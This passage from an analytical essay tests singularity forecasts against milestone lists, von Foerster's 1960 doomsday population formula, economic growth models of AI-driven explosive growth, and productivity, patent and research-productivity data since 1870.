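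The number of listed events from any period is the number that happened multiplied by the share that people remember. A single list can't separate these two factors, but lists made at different dates can, because the number that happened depends on the calendar date, while the share that people remember depends on how long before the list was made the period occurred.

Researchers could check old chronicles and encyclopedias, such as the Nuremberg Chronicle of 1493 or the first edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, to see whether events crowd together just before publication. The two explanations predict very different numbers of recent events for a list made in 1500. With gaps of 49 per cent, as in Korotayev's fit, the one-over-age model would put three or four major events between 1400 and 1490. If the acceleration towards 2029 is real, and the chronicler used Modis's standards, the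 expected number is about 0.25.

Old chroniclers cared more about kings and bishops than about tools, and many thought the world was only about 6,000 years old. A fair test would need to compare milestones of the same kind, perhaps only inventions.

A second approach is to fix the criteria before anyone looks at the dates. For example, judges who don't know what the study is about could count only changes that at least doubled the food, energy or information available to an average person. A third approach is to simulate thousands of histories in which events occur at a steady rate, select events by age, merge them as Modis does, and see how often the result looks like his list.

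There seem to be no published tests of these kinds on lists of milestones. Modis instead compared the results from all 128 events with those from the 56 that appear at least twice, and the new curve with the one from 2002. Both pairs agreed closely, so his result doesn't depend much on which of his events he uses. But all those events come from people who share roughly the same vantage point.

Modis's own lists allow a crude version of the test with different dates. The singularity fitted to his newest list, published in 2026, should still be in 2029 if the acceleration is real, but in about 2053 if it is an effect of selection with a delay of 27 years. Fitting the same hyperbola to the 13 gaps in his new table, by least squares on a logarithmic scale, gives about 2038, and the typical gap differs from that curve by 23 per cent. Setting the singularity at either 2029 or 2053 increases the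 difference only to about 25 per cent, so the list doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Four milestones or one

Another test is to count the milestones since 1995, the date of the last one in the fit. Under Korotayev's formula, each gap between milestones is the time left until 2029 divided by 2.054. The table gives dates in decimal years.

| Starting from | Years left until 2029 | Gap in years | Next milestone due |
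|---|---|---|---|
| 1995.0 | 34.0 | 16.6 | 2011.6 |
| 2011.6 | 17.4 | 8.5 | 2020.0 |
| 2020.0 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 2024.4 |
| 2024.4 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2026.6 |

The fourth milestone was due in August 2026, and the fifth is due in late 2027. The formula therefore implies four canonical milestones between 1995 and October 2026. This count is cautious because it holds the rate fixed until the next milestone. Treating the rate as rising continuously would give between five and six.

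Modis counts one milestone, the emergence of AI in 2023. Nobody could have recognized a milestone from August 2026 within two months, so a fairer number to expect is three, still well above one. In his update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis had already reported a similar shortfall against his exponential curve.

If Modis's count is right, the hyperbola that fitted billions of years of data has failed in the first three decades after the data end. Either a real slowdown or selection by age could explain this. If the singularity moves with the list-maker, to 2053, the milestone after 1995 should come 58 ÷ 2.054 = 28 years later, in 2023. Modis gives the same date for AI, but the model is too rough for an exact match to mean much, and a single gap is little evidence for it.

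The count also depends heavily on who is counting. Modis, who has argued for a slowdown since 2002, combines AI, big data and social media in his latest milestone. Someone who counted these separately would already have three milestones, and adding gene editing would make four. That would split recent events more finely than Modis split the era of the telephone, the car and the aeroplane, but he set no rule in advance against this.

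## Growth curves for population and output, and the date of 13 November 2026

If the figures for early periods are reliable, world population, and to a lesser extent world output, should be better evidence of acceleration than any list of milestones, because someone has to decide which events count as milestones. The best-known forecast from population figures put the finite-time singularity on Friday 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day, so the forecast failed, but it had done surprisingly well for more than thirty years.

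### The doomsday formula

The forecast comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 article in *Science* by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Mora and Amiot. *Doomsday* begins with the standard equation for an animal population, d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, where *N* is the number of animals and *a* is the growth rate. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. If *a* falls in a straight line, the population follows a logistic curve, as fruit flies in a milk bottle roughly do.

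The article argues from game theory that people are different. Animals that can't communicate well have to compete with one another, but people can form coalitions. If those coalitions became close enough, humanity would resemble a single player in a game against nature, and extra people would make that player stronger. So the article lets the growth rate rise with population:

*a* = *a*₀*N*¹ᐟᵏ

where *a*₀ and *k* are constants. The solution is a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, which the article calls doomsday "for obvious reasons". Von Foerster and colleagues fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1960, and got

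*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

where *t* is the calendar year. The estimates typically missed the curve by about 7 per cent.

Since the exponent is almost one, population is nearly proportional to 1 divided by the years left. The annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, and the population doubles in half the remaining time. The article prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its equations give 0.50. At the start of 1960, with 67 years left, the formula gives 1.5 per cent growth and a doubling time of 34 years.

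The article also runs the formula backwards for fun, which gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person, "Adam", 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### How well the data fixed the date

The year 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the data narrowed the date only to about a decade. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

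Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that earlier rulers could have predicted much the same date from the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The margin in 1960 was about 10 years. Most of this improvement comes from the date getting closer. The margin was about a quarter of the remaining time for Charlemagne, who had more than 1,200 years left, and for Elizabeth. It was about 14 per cent for Napoleon and about 15 per cent in 1960.

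The article also defends its forecast on the grounds that it reaches only 4 per cent beyond the last data point. That percentage depends on counting years from the birth of Christ, a date with no special role in the formula. Over that same 4 per cent, the formula takes the population from three billion to infinity.

Quite different singularity dates fit the same population history tolerably well. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a date of about 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. If that curve passes through three billion people in 1960, it gives 5.8 billion for 2020, while the published formula gives nearly 27 billion.

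The fit also gets worse further back. For 10,000 years ago the formula gives about 20 million people, four times Bostrom's figure of 5 million. For the year 1 it gives 95 million, about half of his 200 million. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fitted newer data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found roughly exponential growth at first, with a doubling time of about 2,100 years, then a gradual acceleration, and hyperbolic growth only from about 1700. His fit for that last period puts the singularity in 2030, close to the original date.

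A ruler before Charlemagne might have got a very different answer. In an October 2026 essay in *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall considers an observer in 200 BC who extrapolates the population trend since the start of farming. Nautilus reports that this observer would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000.

### Thirty years of good forecasts

The table compares the formula's value on 1 January of each year with rounded figures for the actual population.

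| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

*Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) gives a population of more than 200 billion for doomsday, but that is the formula's value for the start of 2026. One day before the singularity, the formula gives about 60 trillion people, or one for every two square metres of land. Von Foerster and colleagues expected technology to keep everyone fed, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death".

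Population was ahead of the formula for decades. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead in 1994. SciTechDaily, in *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says it began to fall behind in about 1993. The actual and predicted population curves cross at about that time, so small differences between population estimates could explain the disagreement.

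The growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. According to bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Euronews report, growth peaked in 1963 at more than 2 per cent a year and was below 1 per cent by 2020. The formula gives 1.6 per cent for 1963, rising to 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate was therefore higher than the formula's at first, and fell to the same level in the mid-1970s. By then the population was about 12 per cent larger than predicted, and the predicted figure took nearly twenty years to catch up. The forecasts for around 1990 were good in large part because growth had been first faster and then slower than the formula predicted.

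Birchenall says the formula did better than conventional projections, which underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. That is fair for those decades, but for 2000, a 1958 United Nations projection of about 6.3 billion people was much closer to the actual population than the formula's 6.9 billion.

Even if families had wanted as many children as possible, the formula would have failed soon after 2000. Very few countries have ever grown by 4 per cent a year through births minus deaths alone, and the formula requires the whole world to pass that rate in 2002. Critics at the time objected that the model took too little account of practical limits on the speed of population growth, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Letters to *Science* called the article "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily, though textbooks on ecology, genetics and demography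 went on citing it into the 1980s, usually at face value.

### The day itself

By 13 November 2026, writers mostly disagreed about how seriously von Foerster had meant the forecast. His subtitle makes it conditional, since population will approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". TIME (1960) wrote that he did not really believe in infinite population and wanted attention for a real problem. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, makes the same point in criticizing Birchenall's essay. Von Foerster had told Rocha that the article was a tongue-in-cheek way to show that a model with fixed rules can't describe a population able to regulate itself.

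In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) searches von Foerster's papers for evidence of what he intended. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly said whether he was joking. An earlier draft had humanity "choke" to death, which is less funny than the published wording, in which people are squeezed to death. Von Foerster also misread one letter to *Science* as an attack and wrote a withering reply, then hurried to revise it when he learned that the letter was a joke. MacEachern doesn't think the papers settle the question.

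Some of the coverage got the mathematics wrong. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), which retells an Ars Technica article, calls the predicted growth exponential and says that population would have become infinite if mid-twentieth-century growth rates had continued unchanged. Population can become infinite by a particular date only if the growth rate itself keeps rising. At a constant 2 per cent from 1960, it would have reached about 11 billion in 2026, which is closer to the actual population than the formula was by 2020.

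Researchers in Vienna marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference", which discussed superintelligent computers along with antibiotic resistance and nuclear weapons. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) links von Foerster's singularity to the idea of AI that improves itself ever faster. Both involve feedback, but the end of the population curve says nothing about when such AI might exist. Birchenall offered a joke forecast of his own. By extending Japan's annual population loss of 0.77 per cent to the whole world, he dated the disappearance of humanity to 5 May 3108. (At a steady 0.77 per cent, about two million people would still be alive then, so he must have assumed more than that.)

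### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster's article has little about how coalitions help people survive in greater numbers. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, larger populations produce more ideas, ideas raise food production, and more food supports a larger population.

Let *N* be the population and *A* the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is

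*Y* = *AN*ᵅ

where *α* is between 0 and 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is *A* ÷ *N*¹⁻ᵅ. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that whenever output per person rises above subsistence, the population grows until it is back there. *N*¹⁻ᵅ therefore rises in proportion to *A*, which makes the growth rate of population equal to the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − *α*. If *α* is one half, technology that is 1 per cent better eventually feeds about 2 per cent more people.

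Each person also has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use it. A cow can feed only so many people, but a better way to plough can spread to every farm. So technology improves at a percentage rate *gN*, where *g* is a constant. Putting the two parts together gives

d*N*/d*t* = *gN*² ÷ (1 − *α*)

which is the equation for hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as with Yudkowsky's chip designers.

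Other mechanisms can produce the same curve. Bellina and colleagues derive it by reasoning that reproduction takes two people, so births rise with the number of possible pairs, and therefore with the square of the population. This is hard to believe for humans, because a woman doesn't have twice as many children when the world has twice as many men. Von Foerster and colleagues had considered a similar idea, that mates are easier to find in a large population, but thought that in animals increased competition more than cancelled this out. Kremer's mechanism is much more plausible, but a good fit to a hyperbola can't show which mechanism produced it.

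Kremer therefore looked for other evidence. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If people are the source of ideas, the larger regions should have developed faster, because they started with more people. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, with Australia and Tasmania far behind. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. This fits the theory well, but there are only five cases, and larger regions also tended to have more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

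### Hanson's growth modes

In his 2000 working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson fits estimates of world output over two million years with three growth modes, each with a constant doubling time, rather than with a smooth hyperbola.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times faster |
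| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times faster |

If another mode sped up growth by a factor of 144 to 246, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson also noticed that each mode had increased output by a factor of a few hundred. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, so the industrial mode has only one or two doublings left if it follows the pattern. He concluded that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

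The evidence is weak because three modes give only two changes of speed, and no known law makes a mode end after it has increased output by a certain factor. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also odd, because it requires growth of more than 11 per cent a year, and the world economy has never come close to that. In Hanson's fit, the industrial mode approaches this speed once the slower farming economy no longer holds it back. In his 2008 essay *Economics of the Singularity*, he used a doubling time of about 15 years instead. With that figure, the same method gives a next doubling time between three weeks and three months.

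Because growth within each mode is exponential, Hanson's model has no singularity, and the next mode has to come from something new.

### Roodman's range of futures

Real growth is much less regular than a smooth curve or a set of modes, since plagues, wars and inventions all change its pace. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy published in 2020, the researcher David Roodman accounted for such accidents with a model of world output in which growth at each moment depends partly on the current size of the economy and partly on chance. The effects of chance last, because an economy that grows unusually large in a lucky century will on average grow faster in the next one too.

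Roodman fitted the model to output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and used it to generate many possible futures. In half of them, output becomes infinite by 2047.

This method is better than von Foerster's because it gives a range of dates and allows for random departures from the trend. But it measures only the uncertainty within the model. If the relation between the size of the economy and its growth changed at some point, as it did for population, the range will be misleading. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model would have predicted, which may be due to chance or a sign of such a change.

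Roodman did not expect infinite output either. He took the result as a sign that the human economy's path is unstable and could shoot up or collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the model could produce a crash instead of an explosion. He thought AI was the most plausible route to another acceleration, but this was his own judgement, since the model contains only one quantity, world output.

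### Garfinkel's objections

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, also from 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the data support a hyperbola at all, mainly because the early figures are extremely poor. For world population in the year 1, the historical atlas that Kremer relied on gives 170 million, but the United Nations has used 300 million. Over the next thousand years, population grows by 56 per cent in the atlas and by about 3 per cent in the UN figures, whereas von Foerster's formula requires it to nearly double.

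Output figures are less reliable than population figures, because researchers estimate output for most of history by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at income per person, usually one close to subsistence. A hyperbolic curve for world output before 1700 therefore comes mostly from the population estimates and adds little evidence that growth was hyperbolic.

One reply is that errors of this size hardly matter over the whole period. Even if the figure for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of two, population has grown more than a thousandfold since the start of farming, and growth was far faster in 1960 than in any ancient century. This supports the claim that growth has accelerated over the long run, but not that it accelerated smoothly. The second claim depends on the growth rates of individual periods, which an error of a factor of two can easily hide.

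Garfinkel also argued that a single curve may obscure separate revolutions. If the growth rate rose once with farming and again with industry, and was roughly steady in between, a hyperbola could still pass close to most of the points. The data for the thousands of years between the two revolutions are too weak to show clearly whether the growth rate was steady or kept rising.

Defenders of the single curve can reply that the revolutions may have been products of Kremer's loop. A larger population had a better chance of inventing both farming and the steam engine, and nobody should expect such inventions to arrive evenly. Roodman's model allows for this irregularity. A theory of separate revolutions also needs to explain why each new mode was faster than the last, which the loop explains naturally.

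These are good replies, but they don't give a forecaster a date. If the revolutions were separate, the case for another one depends on whether a suitable technology is on the way, which a curve can't show. If the loop produced them all, the case depends on whether the loop is still working.

### How the loop broke

Population growth has stopped accelerating. Kremer's loop depends on extra food and wealth leading to more people, as they did for most of history. During the demographic transition, death rates fell first, as food, sanitation and medicine improved, and population grew faster than ever. Then birth rates fell too, although families could afford more children than before. Many rich countries went through this change in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and much of the rest of the world followed after 1960. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told DeGeurin (2026,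 *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*) that world population growth peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of von Foerster's article.

ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026), a Czech television report, lists the usual explanations for falling birth rates. Couples planned their families, women spent longer in education and work, and contraception became easier to get. Children cost more to raise in cities, and as fewer children died, parents needed fewer births to be sure that some would survive.

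In November 1960, a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, anticipated part of this when she wrote to von Foerster that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted. MacEachern found her letter among von Foerster's papers, along with a reply in which he agreed wholeheartedly. His article had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep population constant, which by its calculations would have to cut the birth rate by about half. According to SciTechDaily, the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The decline happened mostly without the heavy taxes on large families that the article mentions as one proposal, though some governments, notably China's, used coercion.

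The newest fits have to allow for this turn. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a rounded peak in 2030, after which his curve falls as steeply as it rose. The United Nations expects the peak in the 2080s, at about 10.3 billion people. Its projection looks more trustworthy because it is based on how many young people are alive now and will have children, while Yakovenko's curve is fitted only to the total population. Population counts in the 2030s should show which forecast is right.

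If output grew hyperbolically because population did, the slowdown in population growth removes the reason to expect output to keep growing hyperbolically. Technology can still improve and people can still get richer, but the extra wealth no longer produces proportionally more inventors. Countries partly made up for this by educating more people and moving a larger share of them into research, but that share can't exceed 100 per cent. Machines took over much of the physical work that a larger population would have done, but until recently they couldn't do the inventing.

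### Turning output into researchers

AI might restore the feedback loop between output and research. If machines could do research as well as people, a company or government could use its extra income to build and run more of them, without waiting twenty years for new researchers to grow up.

Tom Davidson examined this argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year, fast enough to double in about 2.6 years. His explanation of the past is close to Kremer's. For thousands of years, higher output led to more labour, more capital and better technology, which together raised output more than proportionally. After the demographic transition, higher output no longer led to more people, and capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating.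 AI that could replace human labour would restore the link between output and labour, because people can accumulate machines like any other capital.

A stripped-down model shows why this could matter so much. Suppose machines do all the work, so that output is *AM*, where *M* is the number of machines and *A* is again the level of technology. A fixed share *s* of output goes into building more machines:

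d*M*/d*t* = *sAM*

If technology stood still, the number of machines would grow exponentially. But another share of output, *c*, pays for research, and new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then

*cAM* ÷ *A*ᵝ

where a larger *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing the growth of machines by the growth of technology shows that *M* eventually rises in proportion to *A*ᵝ. The extra machines therefore exactly offset the growing difficulty of research, and what remains is

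d*A*/d*t* = (*s* ÷ *β*)*A*²

This has the same form as Kremer's equation for population. It produces hyperbolic growth for any value of *β*, although a higher *β* makes the growth slower.

The result assumes that machines do all the work and that no other input runs short. Suppose output also depends on a fixed supply of land, energy, minerals or work that only humans can do. In the usual textbook version, output is then *AM*ᵅ, where 1 − *α* is the share of the fixed inputs, and growth accelerates only if *β*(1 − *α*) is less than 1. If *β* is 3, that share must be below one third for growth to accelerate. The same condition applies in Kremer's model of farmers when ideas get harder to find, with land as the fixed input.

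The textbook version may also overstate growth, because it assumes that plentiful machines can always make up for a scarce input. If they can't, a small amount of work that can't be automated could hold back the whole economy, however many machines there are. Davidson considered this objection and several others, including that no economy at the technological frontier has ever grown at close to 30 per cent a year. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

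Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar view in their 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which gave three reasons why AI might make the world economy grow about ten times faster. An AI workforce can grow along with output, as the human population once did. It can also grow much faster than a human workforce, since building a computer takes less time than raising a worker. And if AI automated a large part of the economy within a few years, output would rise greatly over that period even without a lasting feedback loop.

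They then reviewed nine counterarguments and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. The ones they took most seriously included strict regulation and physical bottlenecks in production. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour in all kinds of work, but did not think high confidence was justified.

Since then, both have helped to build *GATE*, a model that the research organisation Epoch AI released in 2025. It drops the assumption that machines suddenly take over all work. In the model, investors pay for computing power to train and run AI systems that can perform a growing share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, and part of the increase pays for more computing power. Growth can therefore speed up well before automation is complete. Users can change the assumptions about how much computing power full automation would take and how easily AI can stand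 in for the remaining human work. Epoch warns against treating the results as precise forecasts, because nobody knows the right values for many of these settings, and ten thousand years of population figures don't help in choosing them.

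## Whether technological change has been speeding up since 1870

The years since 1870 take up about one second of Bostrom's Earth-year, so electric light, antibiotics and the smartphone all seem to arrive at once. We need ordinary historical records to find out whether change sped up during those years, and these records are far better for this period than for any earlier one.

A forecast based on a finite-time singularity requires the percentage growth rate to rise, not just the amount added each year. By most measures, that rate has not risen over the last 150 years, with AI as the main exception.

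| Measure | Years covered | What happened to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1890–2025 | Rose until about 1950, then fell unevenly |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900 to the present | Rose until 1958, then stopped rising |
| Progress per researcher | 1930s–2010s | Halved about every 13 years |
| Disruptiveness of papers and patents | 1945–2010 | Fell, though critics blame faulty data |
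| Number of US patents | 1860–2016 | Grew roughly exponentially, but faster after 1980 |
| Spread of new technologies | 1820–2003 | Became faster |
| Length of tasks AI can do | 2019–2026 | Doubling time shrank |
| Epoch's index of AI capabilities | 2023–2026 | Sped up in 2024, then held steady |

### Productivity

Economists usually track technological progress through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output divided by the combined input of labour and capital. If a factory makes 3 per cent more goods with 2 per cent more workers and machines, its TFP has risen by about 1 per cent. TFP measures technology indirectly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) explains that TFP also reflects greater efficiency, larger scale and the movement of resources between industries.

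The economist Robert Gordon compiled the best-known long series for the United States. The table combines his figures, as reported in *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016), with the latest official ones. The first row is an estimate based on his chart in Finance & Development (2016), which shows TFP growing almost three times as fast in 1920–70 as in the thirty years before.

| Period | TFP growth per year | Doubling time at that rate | Estimate by |
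|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | About 0.65% | About 107 years | Gordon |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 years | Gordon |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 years | Gordon |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 years | Gordon |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 years | Gordon |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 77 years | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 54 years | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 116 years | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
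| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 70 years | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The official figures leave out farms and government, so they aren't strictly comparable with Gordon's. Still, no period since 1970 comes close to the rate of 1920–70. The recent improvement has also been unsteady. According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), TFP grew by 3.9 per cent in 2021, fell by 1.1 per cent in 2022, and then grew by 1.6 per cent in 2023, 1.5 per cent in 2024 and a preliminary 0.8 per cent in 2025.

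A plot of TFP made in 1950 would have shown acceleration. In Gordon's chart of growth by decade, as described in Prospect's review of his book, the rate rises from 1900 to almost 3.5 per cent by 1950 and then declines unsteadily. In 1961, at the start of the last of the five fast decades, the economist Solomon Fabricant still considered the faster growth since the First World War one of the most interesting facts of his time.

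Labour productivity (output per hour of work) shows the same slowdown. In *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, Gordon (2018) puts its growth at 2.82 per cent a year in 1920–70, 1.75 per cent in 1970–2006 and 0.97 per cent in 2006–16. The decline looks smaller in absolute terms, because later percentages apply to a much larger base. On Gordon's figures, output per hour rose each year by an average of about 6 per cent of its 1920 level in the first period, 10 per cent in the second and 8 per cent in the third. Whether progress sped up or slowed down after 1970 therefore depends on whether it is measured by the absolute increase in output per hour or by the growth rate.

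Western Europe and the richer economies of East Asia slowed even more. Western European labour productivity grew by 4.76 per cent a year in 1950–70 and only 0.55 per cent in 2006–16. Much of the early growth came from rebuilding after the war and adopting inventions that Americans already used, so it is a poor measure of how fast the technological frontier was moving.

One objection is that the statistics miss the benefits of free services such as search engines and online maps. Gordon replies that measurement errors would have to have grown after 1970, shrunk after 1996 and grown again after 2006 to explain the American figures. He concedes that one plausible estimate of these missing consumer benefits adds 0.6 percentage points a year to recent growth. But official figures for the earlier period also missed much of the benefit of running water, refrigeration and the fall in infant mortality.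 Correcting the figures for both periods would probably widen the gap in growth between them.

### The great inventions

Gordon's explanation in *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016) is that some inventions matter more than others, and that an unusual number of important ones came in the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. Many of the changes they brought could happen only once, such as moving from the country to the city, replacing the outhouse with plumbing, or no longer having to carry coal indoors.

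In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, considers the years from 1867 to 1914 the greatest technical break with the past in history. Inventors in this period developed practical dynamos, electric motors and lights, steam turbines, petrol and diesel engines, the telephone, radio, cheap aluminium and a way to make fertilizer from nitrogen in the air. Modern life still depends on most of these, and he sees much later engineering as improvement on them.

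Smil chose his events as freely as anyone who compiles a list of milestones, but a bias towards recent events can't explain his peak, which lies about a century before he wrote. He may have the opposite bias, because when his book appeared, an invention from 1880 had had more than a century to show its importance and one from 1995 had had only ten years.

He also offers measurements that don't depend on choosing milestones. In *Moore's Curse* (2015), an article in IEEE Spectrum, he argues that the rapid progress of computer chips has given people false expectations about everything else. American corn yields have risen by about 2 per cent a year since 1950, and the efficiency of steam turbines in power stations rose by about 1.5 per cent a year during the twentieth century. The speed of intercontinental travel rose from 35 kilometres an hour on an ocean liner in 1900 to 885 on a Boeing 707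 in 1958, or 5.6 per cent a year. Apart from Concorde, airliners have flown at about the same speed ever since, whereas continued growth at the earlier rate would have taken them past 30,000 kilometres an hour by now.

Smil and Gordon place the best years at different times because Smil dates inventions and Gordon dates their effect on output. Decades passed between the first power stations and the fastest growth in productivity. If the delay is similar today, current productivity figures are a poor measure of the importance of current inventions.

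### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists compared progress with the effort behind it. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of researchers here is total research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. In the American economy since the 1930s, this number rose by a factor of 23, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Growth is the product of the two, so it fell to 23 ÷ 41, or about 56 per cent, of its earlier rate. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. Fisher and Severini treat this as a serious problem for people who expect technology to transform society.

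Even computer chips, the best-known example of rapid progress, fit this pattern. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law, but only because research effort grew too. By the 2010s, each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

These results also give a value for *β*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in the earlier model of machines that do research. *β* equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, that is about 7 per cent divided by 35 per cent, or 0.2. For the whole economy it is about 3, because research productivity fell by 5 per cent a year while TFP grew by less than 2. A given improvement has therefore made the next one harder by much less in chips than in the economy as a whole.

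Research productivity can fall even if researchers are as able as before and total progress continues. Some spending goes on duplicated work or on products that mainly take sales from competitors, which would lower measured productivity even if discoveries were no harder to make. But the decline appears in crops, medicines and chips as well as in the national totals, so it is unlikely to come from one faulty statistic.

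### Papers and patents

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure how disruptive new research is. Their index runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how later papers cite a work. Each later paper that cites the work but none of its references scores 1, because its authors apparently no longer needed the older sources. A paper that cites both scores −1, and one that cites only the references scores 0. The index is the average of these scores. If six later papers cite only the work, two cite both and two cite only its references, the work's index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

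Across 45 million papers, the average disruptiveness score five years after publication fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. Across 3.9 million patents, the average score fell by about 80 to 90 per cent between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total grew, so their share shrank.

Missing data may explain much of this decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't record later papers as citing those references, so any later citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) checked 100 papers and 100 patents with perfect scores and no recorded references. It found that 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents did have references in the original documents. Once the analysis accounts for such records, the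 decline disappears for papers and shrinks for patents.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), a defence of the original finding, keeps these records but adjusts statistically for their lack of references. Some decline remains, though it is very small at first. By 1969 papers score about 0.013 lower than at the start of the series, on a scale that spans two points, while having no recorded references raises a paper's score by 0.69. The two sides therefore disagree about whether disruptiveness fell a lot, a little or not at all, but neither finds that it rose.

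Patent counts look more favourable to acceleration. The exponential trend that Bellina and colleagues found began around 1860, after a period of faster growth, and it hides a later change of pace. The US Patent Office granted about 25,000 ordinary patents on inventions in 1900, 62,000 in 1980 and 303,000 in 2016, so growth rose from just over 1 per cent a year before 1980 to about 4.5 per cent after it. (Gordon gives an increase of only 27.9 per cent for 2006–16, but the Patent Office's counts imply 74 per cent.)

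Part of the rise in patents came from changes in who sought them and what they could patent. In 1982 Congress created a specialized appeals court that proved friendlier to patent holders. Software became easier to patent, and foreign inventors came to receive about half of all American patents. Productivity growth was slow for most of this time, which suggests that the typical patent added less to output than before.

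### Faster adoption

New technologies seem to spread faster than they used to. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay was much shorter for newer technologies. It was over a century for steamships and about a decade for the Internet.

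Comin and Hobijn's data exaggerate this trend somewhat because they end in 2003. For a technology invented in the 1980s, they leave out any country that took more than about twenty years to adopt it. A technology that arrives sooner also doesn't necessarily reach more people. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had caught up in how soon they first used new technologies but had fallen further behind in how widely they used them.

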